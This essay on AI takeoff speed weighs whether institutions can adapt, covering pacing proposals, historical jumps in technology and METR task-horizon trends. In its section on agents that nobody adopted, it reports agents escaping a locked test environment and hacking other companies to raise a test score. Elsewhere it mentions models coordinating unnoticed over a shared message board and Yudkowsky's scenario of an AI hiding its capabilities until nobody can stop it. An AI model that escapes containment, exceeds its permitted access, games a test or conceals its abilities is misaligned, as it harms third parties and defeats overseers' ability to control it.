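According to "Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion", the amount of human thinking that goes into research grows by less than 5% a year, while the corresponding AI effort grows about 25-fold. Because ideas get harder to find and researchers get in each other's way, the paper estimates that a century of progress in a decade would take about 600 times as much research effort by the end of the decade, or slightly less than one doubling a year. Even in its conservative scenario, where training runs have stopped growing by the time AI matches human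 researchers, AI research effort grows fivefold a year, or about ten-million-fold over the decade. In the paper's model, that is enough for more than three centuries of progress. AI effort still grows by far more than needed when the requirement is raised to allow for slow experiments and scarce equipment.

"Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" illustrates what this would be like by compressing the events of 1925 to 2025 into ten years. The Second World War lasts about seven months. The Cuban Missile Crisis is over in 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that if they had been forced to decide within 24 hours, they would have chosen a very different course, "filled with far more risks".

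A fast takeoff would be hard to adapt to because human thought, conversation and official timetables wouldn't speed up along with the technology. If everything sped up equally, nobody would notice. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest imagining that the technology of the past century arrived on its real dates, but everyone was awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

If an agency takes two years to write a rule while technology changes ten times as fast as before, the technology will have changed as much by publication as it used to in twenty years. It is as if officials had started work on a rule for mobile phones in 2006, the year before the first iPhone, and published it in 2026. To face no more change than before, the agency would have to finish in 73 days. According to GAO, major American rules normally have to wait another 60 days before they take effect, and in that time technology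 would change as much as it once did in twenty months.

However, a century of progress wouldn't necessarily bring a century's worth of hard decisions. One objection to MacAskill and Moorhouse is that experiments in medicine and physics can't go much faster. They reply that overall progress could still amount to a century's worth if mathematics, computer science and fields that rely on simulation advanced quickly enough. Even if they're right, a century of mathematics would require far fewer decisions from legislatures than a century of new weapons and medicines. Many of the inventions that force public decisions depend on slow physical work, which would give governments more time. Software that breaks into computer networks or manipulates voters is an exception, and would probably arrive early.

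### What people can do beforehand

Cotton-Barratt and Ord give two reasons why most of the work to prepare for advanced AI might come late, even if slow institutions could start early. People don't yet know what form advanced AI will take, so some of today's preparation will turn out to be useless. And most people won't pay attention until the danger seems close. Cotton-Barratt and Ord think that in a slow takeoff, public concern could match or exceed concern about climate change, and could lead to perhaps hundreds of times as much safety work as people had done before. A fast takeoff would leave no time for most of that work. They conclude that safety researchers should mostly prepare for a fast takeoff, because so few others would have time to help.

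Hindsight makes preparation look easier than it is. MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that even a careful observer in 1925 could have foreseen many of the major problems of the following century. People also learn to use and govern a technology partly by making mistakes with it, which they can't do before it exists.

But society has to do some of its adapting in advance. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of an agreement between the United States and China to share the benefits of superintelligence, whoever builds it first. While neither knows who will win, both have a reason to sign, because a guaranteed 20% of the world's power and resources is worth more to a country than a 20% chance of all of it. Once one has won, it has nothing to gain from sharing. Rules against a small group taking over a government are also easier to agree on early, because nearly everyone supports them until it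 becomes clear who might benefit from breaking them.

Other work has to start early because it takes years no matter how good the advice is. Negotiators need time to agree on treaties, and officials need time to learn enough about AI to judge what their advisers tell them. Voters and company boards also can't easily replace a reckless leader during a takeoff, so whoever is in charge when it starts will probably stay in charge until it ends.

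People can't do most everyday learning before a takeoff, but they can work on some of the most important decisions in advance. Governments that put off this work until the takeoff begins will make their shortage of time worse.

### When overseers fall behind

Slow institutions can also lose control of things they already oversee. Sandberg, in *There is plenty of time at the bottom*, compares this to steering a boat. Someone who reacts too late keeps correcting for where the boat was a moment ago, so it swings from side to side. The same thing happens if the boat gets faster and the person steering doesn't react faster. Sandberg argues that an organization is in trouble when its leaders take longer to notice, understand and respond to a problem than the problem takes to change.

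In Eth and Davidson's example of a strong feedback loop, AI software doubles in efficiency five times in less than two and a half months. An inspector who visited the company every three months, and came just before the takeoff, would see no change on that visit but would find software more than 32 times as efficient on the next.

Oversight can fail even when everyone is fast enough to see what is happening. Each part of a system may work properly while the whole behaves badly, or the parts may run at such different speeds that they can't act together. In 2013, oil prices jumped after the Israeli military posted a tweet recalling the Yom Kippur War of 1973. Traders had to act too quickly to check the news first. Once prices were moving, even a trader who knew the tweet was about 1973 could lose money by acting on that knowledge.

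Faster computers don't fully solve this, because nobody can make a good decision before the necessary information arrives. Sandberg points out that a nuclear missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between Moscow and Washington, which is just long enough for the two governments to talk, but only five minutes to fly between Islamabad and Delhi. A better computer could analyze the warning sooner, but it couldn't give leaders much more time to find out whether the launch was an accident.

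If a takeoff leaves people time to act but not to deliberate carefully, Sandberg expects them to rely on "cached" responses, which are plans they made earlier and can carry out at once. Stock exchanges already use a similar measure, circuit breakers, which automatically halt trading when the market moves too sharply. A circuit breaker protects only against the events its designers thought of, and it can make people feel safer than they are. An AI company could likewise agree to pause if its system passed a certain test, but the pause would come too late if the danger first appeared somewhere the test didn't measure.

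### Late benefits, serious mistakes or no response at all

When people say that society wouldn't have time to adapt, they may mean any of three things, and these require very different speeds.

They may mean that the benefits would come late. That can happen without a fast takeoff, as it did with electricity. Even if AI took thirty years to go from human level to superintelligence, hospitals and factories could lag far behind the best systems. The benefits would still arrive, but people could die in the meantime. Bostrom and colleagues point out that people alive today have a strong interest in medical advances arriving soon enough to help them. A cure that reaches hospitals ten years after its discovery comes too late for many patients.

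A stronger claim is that institutions would make serious mistakes. Bostrom and colleagues think international institutions would do worst, because they are weaker than national ones and often take decades to agree on new rules. Existing agreements might also break down as conditions changed. Some of the damage would be temporary, but a mistake about who controls an automated army could do permanent damage. A takeoff lasting several years would be fast enough to cause such mistakes. So would MacAskill and Moorhouse's compressed century, in which governments would have time to act but little time to learn from one decision before making the next.

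The strongest claim is that nobody could respond at all. Slow rule-making is poor evidence for this, because governments don't handle emergencies through two-year procedures. The Cuban Missile Crisis, for example, lasted 13 days. Even in ordinary regulation, GAO notes, American agencies can issue some rules without first asking for public comment if they have a good reason. In a six-month takeoff, a government that understood what was happening could probably act, for example by ordering a company to shut down its data centers, though it might do so badly. A response would be impossible only if the decisive events were over within days or weeks of someone in authority recognizing them.

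Secrecy can make the time society has to adapt much shorter than the takeoff. If a takeoff lasts six months and the government finds out a week before the end, it has one week to respond. So the basement scenario would be dangerous even if the team made fairly slow progress. A large company that hid its best system would create the same problem.

### A takeoff that skips absorption

Yudkowsky makes the strongest claim, and it doesn't depend on any estimate of how long adaptation takes. In his 2021 exchange with Christiano, he calls the wait for a new vaccine "bureaucratic time" and expects such delays to hold back weaker AI systems until a system is capable enough to ignore them and kill everyone.

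Much of that time goes into clinical trials, where researchers have to wait for enough volunteers to catch the disease, so it isn't all bureaucratic. But this makes little difference to Yudkowsky's argument, because an AI trying to kill people wouldn't need to run trials or get a license.

Yudkowsky expects the decisive system to be a research prototype far ahead of anything on sale, so people might have no chance to get used to it. Even if the public had learned to use every AI product on the market, and legislators had written excellent rules for all of them, society might still not be ready for the prototype. Faster approval would bring people the benefits of weaker AI sooner but wouldn't protect them from the prototype.

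More time would help only if people used it to make the prototype safe or to stop anyone from building it, and Yudkowsky doubts that they would. Christiano had written that powerful AI would arrive in a world where "everyone is already freaking out". Yudkowsky answered that the world had supposedly been freaking out about COVID-19 too, yet American regulators had stayed leisurely and rich countries hadn't rushed to build more vaccine factories once they had most of the doses they needed. He has a point about the factories, but governments also closed schools and borders within weeks in early 2020, so they can act drastically when they see a threat as immediate. In Yudkowsky's scenario, they wouldn't see the threat in time, because the AI hides what it can do until nobody can stop it.

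## Why society might adapt, or set the pace itself

The argument that a fast takeoff leaves no time to adapt depends on the assumptions that the world will change as fast as AI research advances and that nobody can slow the research down. Both assumptions have prominent critics. Others expect AI itself to help society keep up, and one researcher has argued that a fast takeoff could be easier to live through than a slow one.

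### Invention is only the first step

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict that AI will take decades to transform the economy, even if laboratories improve it quickly. They expect it to change society through the same slow steps as earlier technologies, and they reject fast takeoff scenarios. By "normal" they don't mean unimportant, since they also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies.

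Researchers first invent a method, such as the language model. Companies then build it into products, and people decide whether to use them. Finally, firms, laws and habits change so that people can make full use of the products. Narayanan uses programming as an example in slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*. Companies built language models into code editors, some people now use these editors to make simple apps, and the last step might be software that fits each user exactly.

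Each step has its own speed limit. Suppose a method takes one year to invent, two years to turn into a product and ten years to spread. An AI that invents the method in a day shortens the whole process from thirteen years to twelve.

Narayanan and Kapoor's *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) gives examples of the later delays. Nearly a year after the first "thinking" models came out, hardly anyone was using them, and use jumped only when GPT-5 began choosing the right model automatically. OpenAI now sends engineers to customers such as the tractor maker John Deere to help them get started. Air traffic control still runs on technology from the middle of the last century, although the need to modernize it is obvious. *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* adds court cases, legal compliance and old computer systems. An AI can't remove these obstacles by improving its own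 design.

Some observers see the same pattern today. Vinsel told a meeting of historians in November that people are adopting generative AI "in the most normal way imaginable" (*GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, 2026).

Narayanan has become more cautious about self-improvement, though. In the 2025 guide, he and Kapoor wrote that their argument would hold even if AI began to improve itself. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July keynote to machine learning researchers, Narayanan (2026) said that it holds "unless and until there is some future discontinuity". He named recursive self-improvement as a possible cause, and this is the discontinuity that people who expect a fast takeoff predict. He isn't very worried about it, and he doesn't think any laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work. In October he defended the comparison with past technologies again on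 The Ezra Klein Show's *Intelligence Isn't Power* (2026).

### Agents that nobody adopted

The main problem with this argument is that an AI able to act on its own doesn't have to wait for anyone to adopt it. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI revealed on July 21 that its agents had escaped from a locked test environment and reached the internet while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. They hacked into at least two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. Neither company had bought the agents or trained its staff to use them.

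Narayanan and Kapoor had written that the benefits and risks of AI appear when companies deploy it, not when they develop it, but in this case the harm came during development. They could answer that the agents still depended on outside conditions, since they could break in only where the victims' security was weak, and companies can strengthen it. That answer works for attacks that leave the victims time to make repairs, but it is much less reassuring if the first serious attack does permanent damage.

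*Lab vs. Life* raises a different objection. Most technologies improve through use, so slow adoption also slows invention. Waymo's self-driving cars have been in development for about twenty years, and each stage required careful trials on real roads. AlphaZero, by contrast, became better at chess than any human in history after only three hours of playing against itself. An AI company that uses its own models for research doesn't have to wait for outside customers either, so slow adoption elsewhere may not hold it back much.

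*AI is not normal technology* accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first, but points out that this doesn't make AI a normal technology. Slow diffusion is a good reason to expect most people to keep their jobs for some time after a takeoff, but it isn't evidence about what a superintelligence could do in the meantime without anyone's permission.

### Letting AI help with the adapting

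Institutions might also speed up by using AI themselves. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends starting now to build AI tools that help people judge evidence, make deals and get advice on decisions, so that governments and companies are already using them when a takeoff starts. It also recommends removing rules that make it needlessly difficult for officials to use advanced AI.

An agency writing a rule has to read public comments, compare options and draft the text, and AI could do much of this in days. AI can also help with safety testing. In April, Anthropic disclosed that it was using Claude to speed up its safety research, according to SiliconANGLE. Yann LeCun, a leading AI researcher, suggests giving everyone a personal AI assistant that blocks manipulative messages from other AIs the way a spam filter blocks junk mail.

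In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) analyzed LeCun's suggestion and other arguments with a method that could help negotiators. They used several language models to break down 1,943 conclusions from one podcast's interviews into their premises, then compared optimists and pessimists about AI. On the risk of human extinction, 82% of the opposing pairs of arguments contradicted each other. On jobs, only 37% did, so in many cases both sides could have been right.

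The method also shows what kind of disagreement remains. OpenAI's Sam Altman and the investor Ray Dalio both expect AI to eliminate jobs, but they disagree about whether the gains will go to a few people and whether the job losses will correct themselves. Evidence could help settle those questions. They also disagree about whether a transition that benefits people on average is worth the instability, and they would have to negotiate that.

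But finding a disagreement is much quicker than resolving it. Koçak and colleagues mention an earlier project in which experts with opposing views on AI risk spent months in structured discussions and barely moved closer together. The ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, notes in *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* that an international standard for managing AI risks took four to five years. AI could draft such a standard in an afternoon, but the countries and companies involved would still have to accept it.

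Governments would have good reasons to take their time. Much of a legislature's authority comes from elected members debating its laws and answering for them. If members approve 2,000 pages of law overnight because an AI recommended them, voters may not see the result as legitimate. Officials also have to decide whether to trust the AI. Checking its advice thoroughly would use up much of the time it saved, but without those checks they would depend on whoever built it.

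AI's help may also come too late. An AI good enough to work out a treaty between the United States and China would probably be good at AI research too, and a company with limited chips may use it for research first. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that some of the hardest problems will arrive before people have a superintelligence they can trust to solve them. So AI is most likely to help society adapt if governments start using it well before a takeoff, while they still have time to learn where it makes mistakes.

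### If the first superintelligence is well designed

*Brief Notes on Hard Takeoff, Value Alignment, and Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Sarma, 2017) argues that if developers had designed an AI correctly, a takeoff lasting minutes, hours or days would be less disruptive than one lasting months or years, because a more intelligent system would act with more information and skill. Takeoff speed measures how fast the AI's intelligence rises, and people may experience much slower changes in the world around them. Sarma thinks the phrase "intelligence explosion" misleads people because it makes them imagine sudden destruction.

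A fast takeoff might disrupt society less than a slow one. In a slow takeoff, companies might spend years reorganizing around a series of mediocre systems, each of which makes some workers redundant and breaks in new ways. A well-designed superintelligence could predict which changes would cause trouble and introduce them only as fast as people could cope. For example, it might invent a hundred medicines in a week and then help hospitals adopt them over twenty years.

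Sarma's argument depends on the phrase "designed correctly", by which he means that the system acts in line with human values and keeps its goals stable while it improves itself. He calls this a key assumption. But the main advantage of a slow takeoff, as Sarma also says, is that people may have time to find and fix design flaws. He leaves out this advantage by assuming that there are no flaws.

A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose a badly designed superintelligence does 100 units of harm, a slow takeoff with good systems does 5, and a fast takeoff with good systems does none. If $f$ and $s$ are the chances of a bad design in a fast and a slow takeoff, the fast one does less expected harm only when

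$$100f < 100s + 5(1-s)$$

If a slow takeoff has a 10% chance of ending badly and a bad design does 100 units of harm, a fast takeoff is preferable only if its chance of ending badly is below 14.5%. If a bad design does 10,000 units of harm, that limit falls to about 10.05%. When failure could mean extinction, even a tiny increase in the chance of failure outweighs the benefit of a smoother transition.

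A slow takeoff would probably make failure less likely, but not automatically. Engineers could study weaker systems before building stronger ones, and governments would have more chances to step in. But people might get used to each new system and stop checking carefully, and AI would be hard to switch off once the economy depended on it. Mass unemployment could also cause unrest before superintelligence arrived, just when governments most needed to cooperate.

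A fast transition can focus attention if everyone knows where the danger starts. Before the first atomic test, for example, physicists calculated whether the bomb could set the atmosphere on fire. But AI developers may not know which training run is dangerous, and in a very fast takeoff the outcome would depend on one team getting the design right on its first attempt. AI agents broke into Hugging Face to get a better test score, which suggests that developers can't yet count on getting the design right the first time.

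Even a correct design wouldn't end every conflict. Sarma gives the example of two people who each want an apple and may fight if there is only one. Superintelligence could produce many apples, but it couldn't let two rival parties govern the same country at once.

### Asking for brakes

Society would have more time to adapt if AI companies slowed down, and this year many people inside those companies asked for a way to do it. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic warned that full recursive self-improvement might make people more likely to lose control of AI. Tech Newsday's *Anthropic calls for global slowdown in advanced AI development* (2026) quotes the company as saying the world should have "the option to slow or temporarily pause" the most advanced work.

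On July 28, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". More than 1,200 people had signed it by the next day (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*), including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (Willison, 2026).

The letter reproduced in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* asked the US government to back international work on the technology and rules that countries would need to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. It didn't call for an immediate slowdown. The signers wrote that society may need more time to deal with new risks, but that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

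Axios describes this as a prisoner's dilemma. Each company might prefer that all of them slow down, but any one of them gets ahead by continuing while the rest wait and loses its position if it slows down alone. Good intentions aren't enough unless each company can check what the others are doing. Altman, who had long favored rapid progress, said after the Hugging Face attack that companies may have to slow down so that society has time "to harden around some of these new capability levels".

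In a September letter, state legislators asked the companies to negotiate a shared pacing framework that outsiders could verify, without waiting for the government to act (New York State Assembly, 2026). They still wanted laws, but expected AI to move faster than legislators could. Amodei shares this worry in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, where he compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a full day to say hello to another tree.

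### Amodei's speed limit

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed a law requiring the most advanced AI developers to assess risks, submit to outside testing and audits, and let independent evaluators work inside the company with access much like an employee's. The government could block risky training. When a company built a much stronger model, it would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using that model to help build the next one. Parekh (2026) reports in the newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero* that Anthropic already follows a 14-day version of this waiting period.

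Five such waits would add 300 to 450 days to a takeoff. The nine-month takeoff in *AI 2027* would then last about 19 to 24 months, which is roughly how long an American agency needs to issue one major rule. Five 14-day waits would add only 70 days. These are upper limits, because human researchers and older models could keep working during each wait. Legislators would also have to define "much stronger" carefully, or a company could avoid the rule by improving its models in many small steps.

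Amodei opposes a general pause, calling it infeasible and undesirable because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, AI has great benefits, and he thinks companies can build it safely. His plan would therefore slow the feedback loop without stopping it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Yudkowsky's organization, wants to go much further. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes a treaty that would halt dangerous advances until AI development can proceed without catastrophic risks, while letting people keep using today's safe applications.

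Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", in which an industry shapes the rules to serve itself. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, likewise describes Amodei as asking the government to impose his own rules on every leading company, and reports that people outside Anthropic received the plan coldly.

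The charge deserves some weight. Anthropic has already brought in evaluators and adopted a waiting period, so it could follow the law more easily than some of its rivals. But the waiting period would also restrict Anthropic, which has some of the strongest models and would gain a lot from using them in research immediately. People outside the company also want similar rules. SB 27, a California bill, would make the largest developers wait after changing a model before using it to automate their own research. They could still sell the model during the wait, so outsiders might get to use it before it helped build its successor.

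China is a harder problem. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as controlling when AIs above a certain level appear within a given jurisdiction, but a country that slows down alone may lose its lead. Amodei wants the United States to cooperate with China on safety while keeping its limits on chip exports. Kokotajlo and Erdil agreed in their November debate that America should stop antagonizing China if it will need a global treaty. Chinese leaders may well regard the export limits as antagonism.

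A pause is also hard to time. Patel subtitled the debate "If we pause now, people still won't understand what's at stake." An early pause might end before most people had seen a reason for it, but the dangerous system might already exist by the time a later one started.

### What a basement team would do to these plans

Pacing AI development works best when there are a few large developers that everyone can identify. Regulators can then inspect them and give each one some assurance that the others are waiting too. Each additional developer requires more inspection and might race ahead while the rest wait.

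Work at a large company can go unnoticed, even by its own managers. *The Pacing of the Frontier* describes how OpenAI spent months training models that had access to what amounted to a shared message board. The company noticed only after the attack on Hugging Face. Evaluators inside a company might catch such things earlier, but they would first need to know which company to evaluate.

The pacing rules in California's SB 27 cover only developers that spent over $1 billion on advanced AI research in the past year and have trained a model with more than $10^{25}$ operations, according to *Analyzing SB 27* by Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), who support the bill and advised one of its sponsors. These limits are sensible if superintelligence comes from the largest companies. But the training run Byrnes imagines would use at most $2 \times 10^{22}$ operations and cost around $13,000, which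 is at least 500 times below the computing threshold and tens of thousands of times below the spending threshold.

Lower limits would catch more projects but be much harder to enforce. To find Byrnes's team, a government would have to track anyone with about ten data-center chips, and perhaps anyone with a few gaming cards. That would mean watching universities, small businesses and private homes, and most of what inspectors found would be harmless.

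Pacing would also give a hidden team more time. A 90-day wait wouldn't help it much, but a halt of ten or twenty years could cover most of the 5 to 25 years in which Byrnes expects the new kind of AI to arrive. Limits on large training runs might encourage talented researchers to look for methods that need very little computing power. Pacing could still slow the team if it needed the biggest companies' models to find the missing algorithm, but otherwise it could keep working while the companies that obeyed the rules waited.

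## Has AI capability advanced in jumps?

A waiting period of 60 or 90 days between AI models helps most when each model is only a moderate step beyond the last. If capability jumps, one step could take AI from manageable to uncontrollable before the wait starts. Yudkowsky and Christiano argue about jumps from historical examples, such as the atomic bomb and AlphaGo, but a few examples aren't enough to show how common jumps are. Estimating that requires examining many technologies with a fixed rule for what counts as a jump.

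### Years of progress in one step

One such rule is to extend the earlier trend and count how many years of expected progress arrived at once. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), last substantially updated in 2020, gives an example. A technology stood at 600 units five years ago and had been gaining two units a year. A new invention then takes it to 800. At the earlier rate, that 200-unit gain would have taken 100 years instead of five, so the invention came 95 years early.

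The researchers, who included Kokotajlo, applied this rule to 38 trends in areas such as ships, bridges, explosives and telegraphs. They found a jump of at least ten years in 20 of the trends, and of at least a hundred years in 15. Much of the historical data is poor, so they also judged whether each jump clearly broke with what came before. Only ten events caused clear breaks of a century or more, and these affected 12 of the 38 trends, or about a third. The share among similar technologies is probably lower, because the group had picked trends that looked likely to contain jumps.

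Nuclear weapons are the most famous case. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports that explosives took about a thousand years to go from half as powerful as TNT, pound for pound, to twice as powerful. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT, a jump equal to some 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate. So Yudkowsky chose a good example. Some other record-breakers mattered much less. The *Great Eastern*, a Victorian steamship, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, but apparently never filled its holds and lost money for years. The Paris Gun of the First World War fired shells 25 miles into the air but couldn't reliably hit a target smaller than a city.

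Jumps were much more common in some kinds of measurement than in others. This table includes the less certain ones.

| What the trend measured | Trends | Trends with a jump of 100 years or more |
|---|---|---|
| A feature of a product, such as the size of a ship | 16 | 11 |
| A basic physical quantity, such as the brightness of a light | 8 | 3 |
| How well a product does its main job, such as cotton cleaned per person per day | 6 | 0 |
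| Everything else, such as deaths from a disease | 8 | 1 |

Someone willing to sacrifice everything else can build an extremely large ship, but making a product suddenly far better at its job is much harder. General AI capability seems closest to the third row, which gives some support to Christiano's view, although six trends are a small sample.

The size of a jump also depends on which curve you draw through the earlier data. If ships were growing exponentially, the *Great Eastern* was about 400 years early. But warships of the period followed a curve that rises toward infinity in the late 1860s, and compared with that curve the ship was only 11 to 13 years early.

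AI Impacts included two AI trends in its study of technological jumps, and neither had a jump equal to even ten years of progress at the earlier rate. One was the rating of the best chess program from 1984 to 2018. The other was image recognition up to AlexNet in 2012, though the researchers had only two years of earlier contest results to compare AlexNet with.

### Why crowded fields seldom jump

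Google DeepMind's safety plan relies partly on AI capability not advancing in large jumps. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, argue that such jumps should be rare in any field where thousands of people and billions of dollars are pursuing the same goal. Researchers in such fields split the problem into many parts. If all the parts are necessary, a breakthrough in one doesn't help much until the others catch up. If the parts can substitute for one another, overall progress is the sum of many contributions, and an unusually good year in one area tends to coincide with ordinary years in others. Like Christiano, they expect researchers to use up the easy gains first.

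AI capability has mostly advanced without jumps so far. Shah and colleagues cite researchers who predicted a language model's average error on 17 tasks to within one percentage point, using models trained with a twentieth of the computing power. Single tasks are less predictable, but when they searched the research on sudden gains, Shah and colleagues found only a few cases in which a model went from guessing to more than 90% correct in one step. GPT-3 did this on a set of math word problems, in a step that used more than ten times as much computing power for training.

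Shah and colleagues mean only that capability rises smoothly as developers put in more computing power, data and research effort, not that it rises smoothly over time. So DeepMind's assumption is compatible with a fast takeoff inside a large company, where AI systems doing research would rapidly increase research effort.

They also accept that history may be a poor guide if someone replaces today's methods with something radically different, which is what Byrnes expects. Their argument is strongest against the idea that an ordinary training run, somewhat larger than the last, will unexpectedly produce a superintelligence.

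### How long a task AI can finish

The best-known record of AI progress comes from METR, which measures the length of the tasks that AI can finish. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and uses the time they take as the length of each task. It then runs a model on the same tasks and fits a curve to show how the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. The model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts it would succeed half the time. A model with a two-hour horizon usually needs much less than two hours to do a two-hour task.

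On November 20, METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best public models can now finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the length of the tasks they can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. The table compares these figures with those METR (2026) gave in January.

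| Period | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2024, on METR's older tasks | 109 days | 10-fold |
| Since 2024, on its newer tasks | 89 days | 17-fold |
| November 2026 update | about 110 days | 10-fold |

Progress sped up, but the change looks more like a steeper trend than a jump. Ryan Greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. Greenblatt had thought much faster progress was possible in 2025, because companies were greatly expanding reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding its successful attempts. Several companies had also finished training runs much larger than GPT-4's. Progress was somewhat faster than before, but Greenblatt saw no very large jumps.

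*METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, predicted that progress would probably slow back down in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning used a sizable share of companies' computing power and could no longer grow so quickly. By November, METR's figures showed little sign of this slowdown. They also don't clearly show a further speedup like the one METR found inside Anthropic, but that study used a different measure, and an average over several years can hide a recent change.

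One of the biggest steps in METR's series came early this year. The best measured horizon rose from about 5 hours with Claude Opus 4.5 to about 12 hours with Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). In January, Cotra had guessed that the best horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of 2026, with a one-in-five chance of more than 40. AI reached the top of that range, about one work week, before the end of the year.

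By AI Impacts' rule, even this step was small. Going from 5 to 12 hours takes about one and a quarter doublings, or eight months of progress at the 2019–2025 rate. The step took two and a half months, so it came less than six months ahead of trend. METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 was very uncertain (5.3 to 66 hours), but even 66 hours would have been less than two years ahead.

That is only weak reassurance, because a ten-year jump in AI would have to be enormous. At the old rate, ten years of progress would multiply the horizon by about 400,000. Opus 4.6 would have had to raise it from five-hour tasks to tasks that take one person a thousand years of full-time work. AI Impacts' thresholds suit technologies that improve slowly, such as ships and bridges. A technology that improves as fast as AI could go through an entire takeoff without a ten-year jump.

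### How far to trust the trend

METR's doubling times are more reliable than its horizons. When METR released its newer set of tasks in January, it had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and estimated the times for the rest. It later warned that measurements above 16 hours on this set were unreliable. The November update added much longer tasks. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) redid the analysis with more realistic uncertainty about how long people take. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But if the people METR timed were unusually fast or slow, every horizon could be off by a factor of 2.3.

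METR's tasks are also neater than most real work, with clear instructions and answers a computer can check. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares an extrapolation of METR's series with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. The extrapolation implies that on September 1 the best AI could do 26.7-hour tasks 80% of the time. Naam's figures for actual work are about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. When Naam compares the same models, the gap is smaller but still 33-fold for OpenAI and 41-fold for Google. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied.

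Tasks inside a company often depend on knowledge that isn't written down, and some of the tasks people give to AI may be impossible, so these comparisons don't prove that METR's trend is wrong about the kind of work it measures. But they suggest that an AI with a week-long horizon would still be far from able to replace an employee for a week. If progress on everyday work is slower than on METR's tasks, that is further evidence against a jump so far.

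### Two test scores that leapt

Other tests seem to show very large jumps. The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents freelance projects that people had paid for, and counts how often the result is at least as good as the human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reports about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2.

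Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose even faster. The test puts AI in unfamiliar game-like environments without explaining the rules. When it launched in March 2026, people could solve every environment and the best AI models scored under 1%, according to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test. By November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% and Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup, according to Mowshowitz's reviews of the models. Astra scored 100% on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, so scores depend partly on how testers connect a model to the test.

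A score can leap like this while the underlying ability rises steadily. Suppose a task has ten steps, and a mistake in any of them ruins the result. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time finishes the whole task with probability

$$0.80^{10} \approx 0.11$$

If its success rate per step rises to 95%, it finishes the task about 60% of the time. The next table shows what happens when each new model makes half as many mistakes as the one before.

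| Success on each step | Success on the whole task |
|---|---|
| 60% | 0.6% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 97.5% | 78% |

Someone who saw only the right-hand column might think the second model was a breakthrough. If freelance projects worked this way, the three scores on the Remote Labor Index would correspond to success rates of 69%, 86% and 92% per step. Real projects don't have exactly ten steps, and an agent can sometimes go back and fix a mistake, but the example shows how a modest improvement in reliability at each step can produce a large jump in the share of projects completed.

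The same arithmetic helps explain METR's trend. If a model has a 2% chance of making a fatal mistake in each hour of work, it has a 50% chance of finishing a 34-hour task. At 1%, it has the same chance of finishing a 69-hour task. A horizon that doubles every 3.6 months could therefore come from halving the rate of fatal mistakes over the same period.

Test scores also tend to jump because of how people design the tests. Nobody learns much from a test that every model already passes, so designers choose tasks that current AI can't do. Scores on a new test therefore start near zero and can only stay there or rise. Sarma and colleagues note that scores on leading tests often reach the ceiling within two years.

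Still, the leap was partly real. A customer who hires a freelancer wants a finished project, and one with only nine of its ten steps done well may be worthless. Shah and colleagues acknowledge a similar point against their own side of the argument, that although researchers can often find a smoother measure after a score has leapt, they couldn't necessarily have used it to predict the leap. For a freelancer, AI went from almost no threat to a serious competitor in 13 months, even if its underlying abilities improved smoothly.

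### Revenue without a takeoff

Christiano's view also implies that AI will earn enormous revenue before superintelligence arrives. He proposed this as a test in a 2023 online exchange with Byrnes.

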